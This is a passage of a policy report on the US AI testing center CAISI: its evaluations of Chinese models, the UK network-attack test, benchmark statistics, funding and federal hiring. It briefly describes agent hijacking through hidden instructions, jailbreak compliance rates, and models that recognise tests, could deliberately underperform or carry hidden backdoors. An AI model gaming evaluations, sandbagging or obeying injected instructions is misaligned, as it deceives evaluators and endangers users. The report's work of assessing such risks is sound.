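| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 benchmarks | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on the hacking test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
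| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the U.S. frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and a simulated network | Leading U.S. models | 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

The most useful result is that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed American models by more on private tests than on public ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models then two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro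 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it had run the model correctly.

These precautions matter because the evaluator's superiors have an interest in the outcome. When Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, he said it was clear that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI's later results did not always favor American companies. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

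The table is weak evidence that the Chinese lag shrank from eight months in May to about six in July, because CAISI changed its set of tests in between. The July set left out ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 had scored 79 percent. The gap looked narrower in hacking, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

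Several of the reports also cover security. In 2025 DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it never refused during ten tasks that asked it to develop software attacks. CAISI also points out that a user who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

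The published evaluations are much less informative about the other catastrophic risks. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Detailed but useless advice would therefore make a model look more dangerous than a short, accurate answer would. The hijacking test is the closest the reports come to testing for loss of control, but federal guidance classes a hijacked agent as misuse. None of the reports measures how often a model exceeds its instructions when nobody is attacking it. CAISI may well have tested these things privately, but no results are public.

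### The British institute's network test

UK AISI's best-known test of 2026, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network. Experts built a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from gaining a first foothold to stealing protected data, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later saved version of the model had done so in 6 of 10.

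The joint July report used the same network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the test network has no active defenders, doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a route to the end. A real network may have no such route, or may have a security team that stops the intruder early.

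Results like these require people to design and maintain the network and money to run long attempts, each of which can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI also needed Anthropic's cooperation twice within about a month to test two versions of the same model. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding.

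Transformer also found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. Since these companies are American and CAISI is their own government's test center, this suggests that CAISI found few or none, but it may have told the companies privately or given its findings only to officials with clearances. The July report also shows that CAISI can use a British test through cooperation, without building every test itself. This depends on the British being willing to share.

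### How much can ten attempts show?

Mythos's improvement from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 a month later could be luck, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent for the first result and 26 to 88 percent for the second (using the exact binomial method and assuming that the attempts are independent). If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 percent of the time.

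How many attempts would be enough? Suppose the true rates are 30 and 60 percent, and a tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A standard approximation gives the number of attempts per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

So the tester needs about 40 attempts with each version, or 4 billion tokens per version at the full token limit. Small samples can still reveal large differences. If Kimi K3 and the best American model were equally able, a gap as large as 1 success in 10 for Kimi K3 and 7 in 10 for the American model would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

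Testers can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps a model completes, but the steps are not equally difficult. According to TechInformed, later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An advance from step 26 to step 28 may therefore represent more progress than one from step 6 to step 8.

Some decisions don't depend much on the exact success rate. An attacker can try again, and a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. An official deciding whether hospitals need to prepare could reasonably have acted on the April result. Judging how fast models are improving, or whether a new safeguard has made any difference, requires the more precise figure.

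A model's score also depends on which questions the test includes. ExecutiveGov explains that NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an AI model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time. Its score on that set is certain, but if the 100 are a random sample of questions on a larger subject, its accuracy on the whole subject could easily be 8 points higher or lower. NIST has proposed a statistical model that accounts for this variation and tried it on results from 22 frontier models.

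Statistical error bars don't cover differences in how testers run the same benchmark. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report gave it 24 percent later the same month. The difference is too small to change anyone's opinion of the model, but larger than the error bar would suggest.

### Where the tests fall short

Some models can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This awareness undermines propensity evaluations the most. A model that leaves a fake company's files alone because it has recognized that the company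 is fake may behave differently in a real one.

Tests of ability are more reliable, since a model that takes over a simulated network has the skill whether or not it detects the simulation. A model could still deliberately do badly. Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test, and they can make their scenarios more realistic. Both measures help, but a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it.

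A hidden backdoor is harder still to find, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models that their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. IFP describes testing for backdoors as an open research problem, so hiring more people to run existing tests would not close this gap.

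Tests also become too easy as models improve. On one of CAISI's high school mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and the four models compared with it scored between 97 and 100, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Evaluators respond by writing harder tasks, and ExploitBench could still measure improvement in July 2026, when Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. But harder tasks take longer to write, and by July an open-weight model could complete the 20-hour network attack that only the strongest models had been able to finish.

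IFP assumes in its cost estimate that most tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". CAISI's experience suggests this is too optimistic for hacking tests. CAISI used the benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench in its December 2025 evaluation, but by July 2026 it listed both as historical. A budget that covers building tests only once will probably be too small.

Benchmarks can also be contaminated or broken. Contamination happens when questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model remembers the solution instead of working it out. This is one possible reason for DeepSeek's better results on public tests, although a developer can also choose to report the tests on which its model does well. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which evaluators keep private. But testing a closed model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there, so the test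 becomes less private with use. CAISI notes that the "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 questions may have reached a limited number of outside parties. Other researchers also can't check an unpublished test for mistakes.

A flawed test can give a model the wrong score even if the model has never seen it. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by reading the whole record of the agent's actions, but this takes skilled staff a long time. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. For simpler tests, NIST introduced a draft of good practices in *Towards Best Practices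 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but said that consistent practices were only starting to emerge.

Time is often the tightest constraint on evaluators. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, early enough to inform officials before the weights could no longer be recalled. But they could run only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They called the results preliminary and gave that score a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

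CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 more thoroughly but much later. Z.ai published the weights on June 16. CAISI's report is dated July 8 but cites a stock market value from July 17, so readers got it at least a month after the model's release. Evaluators can shorten such delays by preparing tests and secure computers in advance, and by continuing to test after release. Later testing can still lead to a fix or withdrawal of a closed American model, but for open weights it can only help potential victims prepare.

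## How much money does the work get, and how much would it need?

Preparing tests and secure computers in advance takes money, and CAISI has had little of it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. (Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026.) Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million, so NIST could spend less on the center.

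Many accounts put CAISI's budget at about $15 million because they include a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps civilian agencies pay for better technology, lent the center $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts $5 million of that on top of each year's appropriation. The loan was mainly for testing models and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, which is only part of CAISI's mission.

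CAISI may also have to repay some of this money. The fund's managers set a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new projects in February 2024 and began prioritizing full repayment in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If the 2024 rule covers CAISI's loan, the center owes at least $5 million.

### What Congress has done for fiscal 2027

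In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, an increase of about $16 million. According to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Two months after the request, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

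In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST's budget office shows CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million, rather than to $27 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The extra million is probably a routine adjustment counted twice, since the $10 million appropriation, the $0.947 million adjustment and the $16.053 million expansion add up to exactly $27 million.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed less. Its report on the spending bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) provides "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI and directs NIST to use part of it for grants on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. That would leave CAISI with less for its own work than it had in 2026, counting the loan. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

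The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* accompanies the Senate's version, and its summary supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), a stopgap law runs until December 11 and keeps military construction largely at fiscal 2026 levels. CAISI's funding presumably stays near its 2026 level too. In *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, Neenan (2026) thought Congress might need another stopgap after December 11.

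CAISI probably started fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than it had the year before. The loan covered spending only through September 2026, so unless the center saved some of it, its budget fell from $15 million to $10 million. A second loan of the same size would be hard to get, because appropriators in both chambers have proposed only $5 million in new money for the entire modernization fund.

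### Bills that would allow more

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money through an appropriation. If H.R. 9363 and the House spending bill both passed as they stand, CAISI would get at most $15 million of the $20 million authorized.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican sponsoring the bill, calls $20 million insufficient. At the House Science Committee's June meeting on the bill, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by appropriators, which was $20 million at the time.

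Obernolte repeated his estimate of "closer to $100 million a year" at the July hearing. His broader draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would authorize the same amount. The estimate has support in both parties, but Obernolte hasn't published a calculation for it.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP published such a calculation in May 2026. It listed the tasks that the *AI Action Plan* and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had given CAISI, estimated how many people each would need, and priced two versions of the center. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year, close to the administration's request. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have little time to work with the intelligence agencies. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million. It could run more tests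 more often, help direct intelligence collection on foreign AI projects, and analyze reports of AI-enabled attacks on banks and utilities.

IFP divides the work into four workstreams, which together cost $52 million of the $84 million total in the equipped version. The other $32 million pays for leadership and support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing. In the table, the first four amounts are IFP's own, and the rest are calculated from the total and IFP's published percentages.

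| Item | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | 13.7 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 |
| Extra overhead (10% of personnel costs) | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10% of personnel plus overhead) | 7.1 |
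| Computing (8% of personnel plus overhead) | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84.0** |

As a formula, with P for the cost of all personnel:

Total = P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

A total of $84 million implies a P of about $64.7 million.

IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies by 1.8, a figure from NIST's accounts, to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs. At that rate, the equipped center would have about 185 employees. Adding a share of the overhead, contracts and computing brings the cost per employee to about $454,000, so $26 million pays for 57 people, $15 million for 33 and $10 million for 22.

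The administration's request would add 34 posts for about $16 million, or $472,000 each. That is within 4 percent of IFP's figure for the cost per person, so it roughly supports that figure, but it doesn't show whether CAISI needs 57 people or 185.

The figure for support staff is harder to reproduce. IFP says it assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, but $12.7 million would pay for about one for every four. IFP's stated ratios give a total of $74 million to $79 million instead of $84 million. Senior leadership posts may account for the difference, which is too small to affect the main argument. IFP doesn't claim great precision, since its summary says CAISI needs "at least" $84 million and its appendix says "up to" $84 million.

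### How sensitive is the total?

Because IFP calculates everything else as a percentage of personnel costs, a 25 percent rise in the cost of each employee raises the whole budget by 25 percent. Computing can change the total even more, as the following variations on IFP's estimate show.

| Assumption changed | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Personnel costs 25% higher | 105 |
| Computing at 20% of personnel plus overhead | 93 |
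| Computing at 50% | 114 |
| Computing at 100% | 149 |
| Personnel costs 25% higher and computing at 50% | 142 |

The computing share is the weakest assumption, because a testing center's computing needs depend less on the size of its payroll than on how many models it tests, how often, and how long each attempt runs. For example, forty full-length attempts at UK AISI's network attack test would take 4 billion tokens. If a developer charged $5 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 for one version of one model. Ten tests of that size on each of 30 model versions would cost $6 million, slightly more than IFP's computing allowance for a year.

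CAISI might pay less if developers gave it free access to their models or if the Energy Department lent it supercomputers. But testers will probably want to run longer attempts as models become able to work longer without help, which would raise costs. A better estimate would start with a list of planned tests and the cost of each.

IFP also expects CAISI to do most of its building early and then move its engineers to other work, such as running the tests. If hacking tests keep going out of date within months, the engineers will have to keep building new ones, and CAISI will need other people to run them.

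Other assumptions leave out costs the government would still have to pay. IFP expects the Energy Department and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so those experts' time isn't in CAISI's budget. It also keeps its staffing estimate for backdoor research low because people outside government can do much of that work. But some of the $84 million has little to do with catastrophic risk. The fourth workstream, for instance, includes promoting American standards abroad.

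These points make $84 million a reasonable planning figure, with a wide margin of error. The estimated cost of a proposed larger center, known as CAISI+, is $67 million to $155 million a year, a range about as wide as the one in the table.

### Is Britain's budget six, eight or ten times larger?

Published comparisons of CAISI's funding with UK AISI's differ mainly because they use different American figures. Transformer puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. It includes the loan in the American figure, for a total of $15 million, which implies a British budget of a little under $90 million. The Associated Press article carried by ABC News says CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as UK AISI. It counts only the $10 million appropriation, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The gap between the two British figures could easily come from rounding or exchange rates.

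Some people also cite a ratio of ten. Given the $10 million appropriation, that ratio would require a British budget of $100 million, which is higher than either article implies. Six is the fairest ratio for fiscal 2026 because CAISI could spend the loan that year. With the loan period over, eight or nine is closer.

IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That number is hard to reproduce. Total federal spending is roughly four times total British public spending, so a British institute's $85 million would scale up to about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. There is also little reason to expect costs to grow with the size of a government, since testing a model takes the same work in any country.

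Absolute budgets are a better guide, although they don't cover everything either government spends. The American figure leaves out the NSA, the weapons laboratories and NIST's AI work outside CAISI. Congress set aside $55 million for all of NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's $10 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). That advocacy group organized a letter from 26 companies, universities and other groups asking for more.

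UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's money but only a little over three times its staff, so it has nearly twice as much to spend per employee. Technical salaries are generally lower in Britain than in the United States, so much of the difference presumably goes to computing, contracts and grants. This is another reason to doubt IFP's 8 percent share for computing. UK AISI is also a poor independent check on IFP's total, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing levels to help make its estimate.

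### Money from elsewhere

CAISI could get more money without waiting for a larger appropriation. IFP describes several other sources, most of which the administration could use without a new law.

The largest source is NIST's main research account. IFP puts it at about $1.1 billion and says agency leaders can move roughly 70 percent of it between projects. The amount within reach is smaller than this suggests. Gates and Szakal put the account at $1.25 billion in fiscal 2026, but Congress had reserved $405 million of that for particular projects, leaving $844 million for NIST's laboratories. For fiscal 2027, the administration's request would cut laboratory funding to $729 million, and the House bill would cut it to $725 million. Raising CAISI from $27 million to $84 million would take about 8 percent of the remaining laboratory funding. NIST could afford that, but its other laboratories would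 lose money for the second time in a year. The request would already cut biotechnology, a field CAISI needs help with, by $19 million.

The Commerce Department also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time needs. It would suit a secure computing facility or a large batch of new tests better than permanent salaries, which CAISI would have to find money for again the following year.

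Other agencies can pay CAISI directly under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another. The Pentagon, for example, could pay CAISI to test a model before deploying it. Agencies can also lend staff to CAISI without charge. IFP considers these arrangements too piecemeal to support even the limited version of the center. They could also lead CAISI to focus on what paying agencies want tested, and there may be no agency willing to pay for tests of a general danger such as loss of control.

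Congress would have to act before private money could fund the work. The EPIC Act, introduced in two successive Congresses, would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept gifts from companies and philanthropies. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects more quickly and flexibly than a federal agency can.

The worry is that AI companies would be funding the office that tests their products. Even if a donor never asked for a favorable result, staff might hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding shortly before the donor decided whether to renew a grant. NIH, which has had a foundation since the 1990s, has had a similar problem. In 2018 it shut down a study of moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought money for the study from alcohol companies, which were paying through the foundation.

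IFP's proposal partly addresses this worry, because Congress would still pay for CAISI's core work and the foundation would support extras such as fellowships. That separation would need firm rules, such as a ban on fellows testing the models of a developer whose money pays them, and public disclosure of who gave what. Even with those rules, private gifts would be a poor substitute for appropriations, since donors can stop giving when they dislike the results.

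The next opportunity for a large and lasting increase is the president's budget request for fiscal 2028. IFP wants it to include the full $84 million. But that fiscal year doesn't begin until October 2027, and the money will be delayed further if Congress is late again.

### Is money the main constraint?

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy say CAISI could use more resources. Kratsios told the July hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" because the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity.

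The British comparison also supports this view. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, yet it has a stronger public record of finding flaws in American models. Its larger budget is probably part of the reason, along with developers' willingness to give it access.

The opposing view is that CAISI's findings have too little influence on decisions, however good they are. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration used export controls to take it offline, and that the results seem to have had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders made the decision among themselves. Nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A larger budget might have produced a more thorough test, but the same people would have made the decision, and the reported ban on publishing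 would have remained.

Testing is limited more by money than by authority, because 22 or 33 people can't build new tests, run them on every important model and study the results in the days before a release. Lack of authority is the bigger obstacle when a developer refuses access to its model or when someone has to be made to act on a bad result. The case for raising CAISI's budget to at least the $27 million request is therefore strong whatever Congress decides about its powers. The case for going straight to $84 million or $100 million is weaker, because CAISI would first have to hire 150 or so specialists, and federal pay limits make it hard to recruit even a few.

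## Why is technical talent hard to hire and keep, and what would help?

A fully funded CAISI would have to hire about 150 specialists from several different fields. Machine-learning engineers build the scaffolds and get the best performance out of a model. Cyber operators, who break into networks for a living, can tell whether a crash caused by a model would let an attacker take over the program. Biologists and weapons scientists write and grade the questions in their fields, and the weapons scientists also need security clearances. Someone also has to explain to a cabinet officer, who may have only ten minutes, what three successes in ten attempts means for the banks. Few people can do two of these jobs, so even a small center needs a wide mix of staff.

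CAISI probably has a few dozen staff, though the best estimate is indirect. According to AI Directory, UK AISI claims to have over 100 technical staff, and Transformer counts more than three times as many staff at UK AISI as at CAISI. The estimate roughly fits the 33 people that CAISI's 2026 budget could have paid for, but it is loose because UK AISI also employs people who aren't technical.

Transformer reports, however, that many regard CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. The government can evidently attract a few excellent people, but it struggles to attract many quickly and to keep them.

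### Pay, delay and company stock

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares federal salaries with those at AI companies. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at the companies in the comparison earned more than $500,000. An engineer who left such a job for two years at the top of the federal scale would give up at least $600,000 before tax, and a leading researcher would give up far more.

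Bonuses close little of the pay gap. An agency can add up to 25 percent of salary on its own, or up to 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the pay scale already reaches $244,000 with a 25 percent bonus, so OPM approval can add only $6,600 more.

Britain's experience suggests that pay isn't decisive. UK AISI has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite Britain's lower technical salaries, although private salaries are lower there too, so recruits may give up less. Mahmood also observes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission and its resemblance to a start-up. A government testing center can offer the mission, but researchers who want to publish may hesitate to join an office that the administration has told to stop publishing.

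Hiring is also slow. GAO took about 103 days on average to fill its mission-critical posts in fiscal 2024, according to a Government Executive item that runs beside DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026). Other agencies may be faster or slower, but in 103 days the models a new tester was hired to study could become outdated.

Security clearances also delay hiring. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the support offices that handle clearances were overworked, and the acting director, Nick Andersen, wanted to hire more people for them. An agency that cuts its support staff will presumably take longer to replace its other employees.

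Federal ethics rules restrict employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer who owns shares in an AI developer usually has to sell them or stay away from the work. A model tester who stayed away couldn't do the job. Mahmood says experienced people hesitate to join partly because they would have to sell most of their equity in private technology companies. Selling may cost them more than the pay cut, since they lose any later rise in the share price, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell on short notice.

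### Three directors in four months

Candidates also have to consider whether the job will last. In early 2025 NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a post. Such dismissals are especially damaging to a young field, because most of its specialists are recent hires.

CAISI's leadership was no more secure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express. With the average hiring time GAO reported, someone who applied for a job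 the week Fall took over would have started after he left.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director while continuing to run NIST. The center still had no permanent head in November, the Associated Press reports. It also wasn't entirely clear who was managing it. Reuters relays a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to co-manage the center around April, and that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them. Three officials are close to a tenth of the staff in an office of a few dozen people.

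The Burns case probably did the most harm to recruitment. CAISI most needs people who have recently worked at a frontier developer, and his removal showed them that their employer's quarrels with the president could end a government career within a week.

### What CISA lost

CISA's losses were much larger. Its workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in the latest count available in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. That is a 28 percent drop, which many accounts round up to a third.

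CISA lost expertise along with staff. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the probationary employees who lost their jobs included members of CISA's red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses before real intruders do. Their skills would have been useful for the classified hacking benchmark that CISA must help build under the June order. Virtually all of the agency's senior officials had left by mid-2025, according to an internal memo described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In November 2025, CISA's then acting director told staff that about 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

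A month later the administration was ending a pay incentive that covered nearly half of CISA's employees. Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025) notes that critics had good reason to complain, because some of the money went to people without critical cybersecurity skills. But the incentive was also meant to help CISA compete with private employers, and the agency ended it after losing staff, when further departures would be especially harmful.

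The government then changed course. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted to recruit about 600 people over roughly a year. By November 25 CISA had waived its hiring limits and added more than 200 people, and it expected over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

These numbers don't account for people who left in the meantime. According to figures cited at a congressional hearing on November 19, CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, so either departures had continued or the figures were out of date. If all 600 recruits arrived and nobody else left, the agency would have about 3,000 people, still 300 fewer than before the cuts. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more CISA positions. Some of those may already be vacant,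 but the proposal is unlikely to reassure recruits.

According to IBTimes UK, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned that former employees will be hard to win back after officials publicly criticized the agency and pushed people out.

### What the remedies can do

The government already has several ways around its normal hiring and pay rules. The table draws on Mahmood and IFP, with later figures for the Tech Force, a federal program that recruits engineers for short terms.

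| Route | What it changes | Can pay exceed $195,200? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Skips most rules on ranking and selecting applicants | No | Open for technical AI posts through 2028 |
| Excepted service | Takes posts out of the competitive hiring system | Yes, for some posts | In use; OPM could widen it |
| Senior technical pay scales | Give NIST separate grades for senior specialists | Yes | Available |
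| Critical position pay | Raises the limit for a particular post | Yes, even above $250,600 | Needs OPM's approval |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loans | Bring in staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Depends on the arrangement with the lender | Available |
| U.S. Tech Force | Recruits engineers centrally for one or two years | Barely; the range is $150,000 to $200,000 | Nearly 500 hired |
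| Tech Force Reserve | Lets people work up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs | Not yet settled | Proposal |
| Highly Qualified AI Experts | Lets each agency hire up to 20 experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules | Yes | Proposal |

Direct hiring makes selection faster, but as Mahmood concedes, the greater challenge is attracting suitable candidates. The record of direct hiring supports that view. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI began a government-wide hiring drive that relied on such flexible authorities, and by July 2024 the White House had counted more than 200 hires, a respectable number for nine months. But the drive covered every use of AI in government, and relatively few of the recruits would have tested models for dangerous abilities. Many were probably still on probation when the dismissals of early 2025 began.

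The excepted service and the senior pay scales are more useful to CAISI because they also raise pay. IFP says that senior researchers and team leaders will need more than the General Schedule allows, which both can provide. CAISI could use them now if it had the money. They still wouldn't match industry pay. Mahmood's proposed expert program, which copies an authority the Pentagon has had since 2003, would loosen the limits further. Twenty experts, a small addition to a large department, would be a big one for CAISI.

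Borrowing staff from outside the government avoids part of the pay problem, because the lending institution can share the cost. This works well for biology and chemistry, where much of the talent is in universities, but less well for machine learning, because the loan program doesn't normally cover employees of commercial AI companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program for private-sector employees, and Mahmood proposes extending it to AI jobs across the government. Agencies can also borrow from each other, as CAISI does through NIST's TRAINS taskforce. This helps them find people with clearances and classified knowledge, but it doesn't increase the total number of federal experts.

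The Federation of American Scientists suggests hiring entirely outside the civil service. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center to support the Commerce Department. Outside organizations run such centers under contract, so their staff are not on the General Schedule. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have long employed scientists this way.

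### The Tech Force and its reserve

OPM announced the Tech Force in December 2025, with a plan to place about 1,000 engineers and other specialists in federal agencies. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This is the best evidence that many technical people will consider government work if someone asks them and applying is easy. By late November 2026 it had hired nearly 500 people, about half its target.

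Most of that work, though a reasonable use of engineers, has little to do with catastrophic risk. The White House says the recruits are there to secure government systems, and one fellow is leading work on a federal website, America.gov, according to Nextgov/FCW. Some of the 500 may be the cybersecurity specialists that the June order called for, but the published total doesn't show how many are, or how many can evaluate a frontier model.

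Agencies pay the fellows' salaries, which puts small offices at a disadvantage. Mahmood suggests that Congress provide $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of the cost. That sum is about right, since 1,000 fellows at $150,000 each would cost $150 million. With the subsidy, CAISI could hire three engineers for what it would otherwise pay two.

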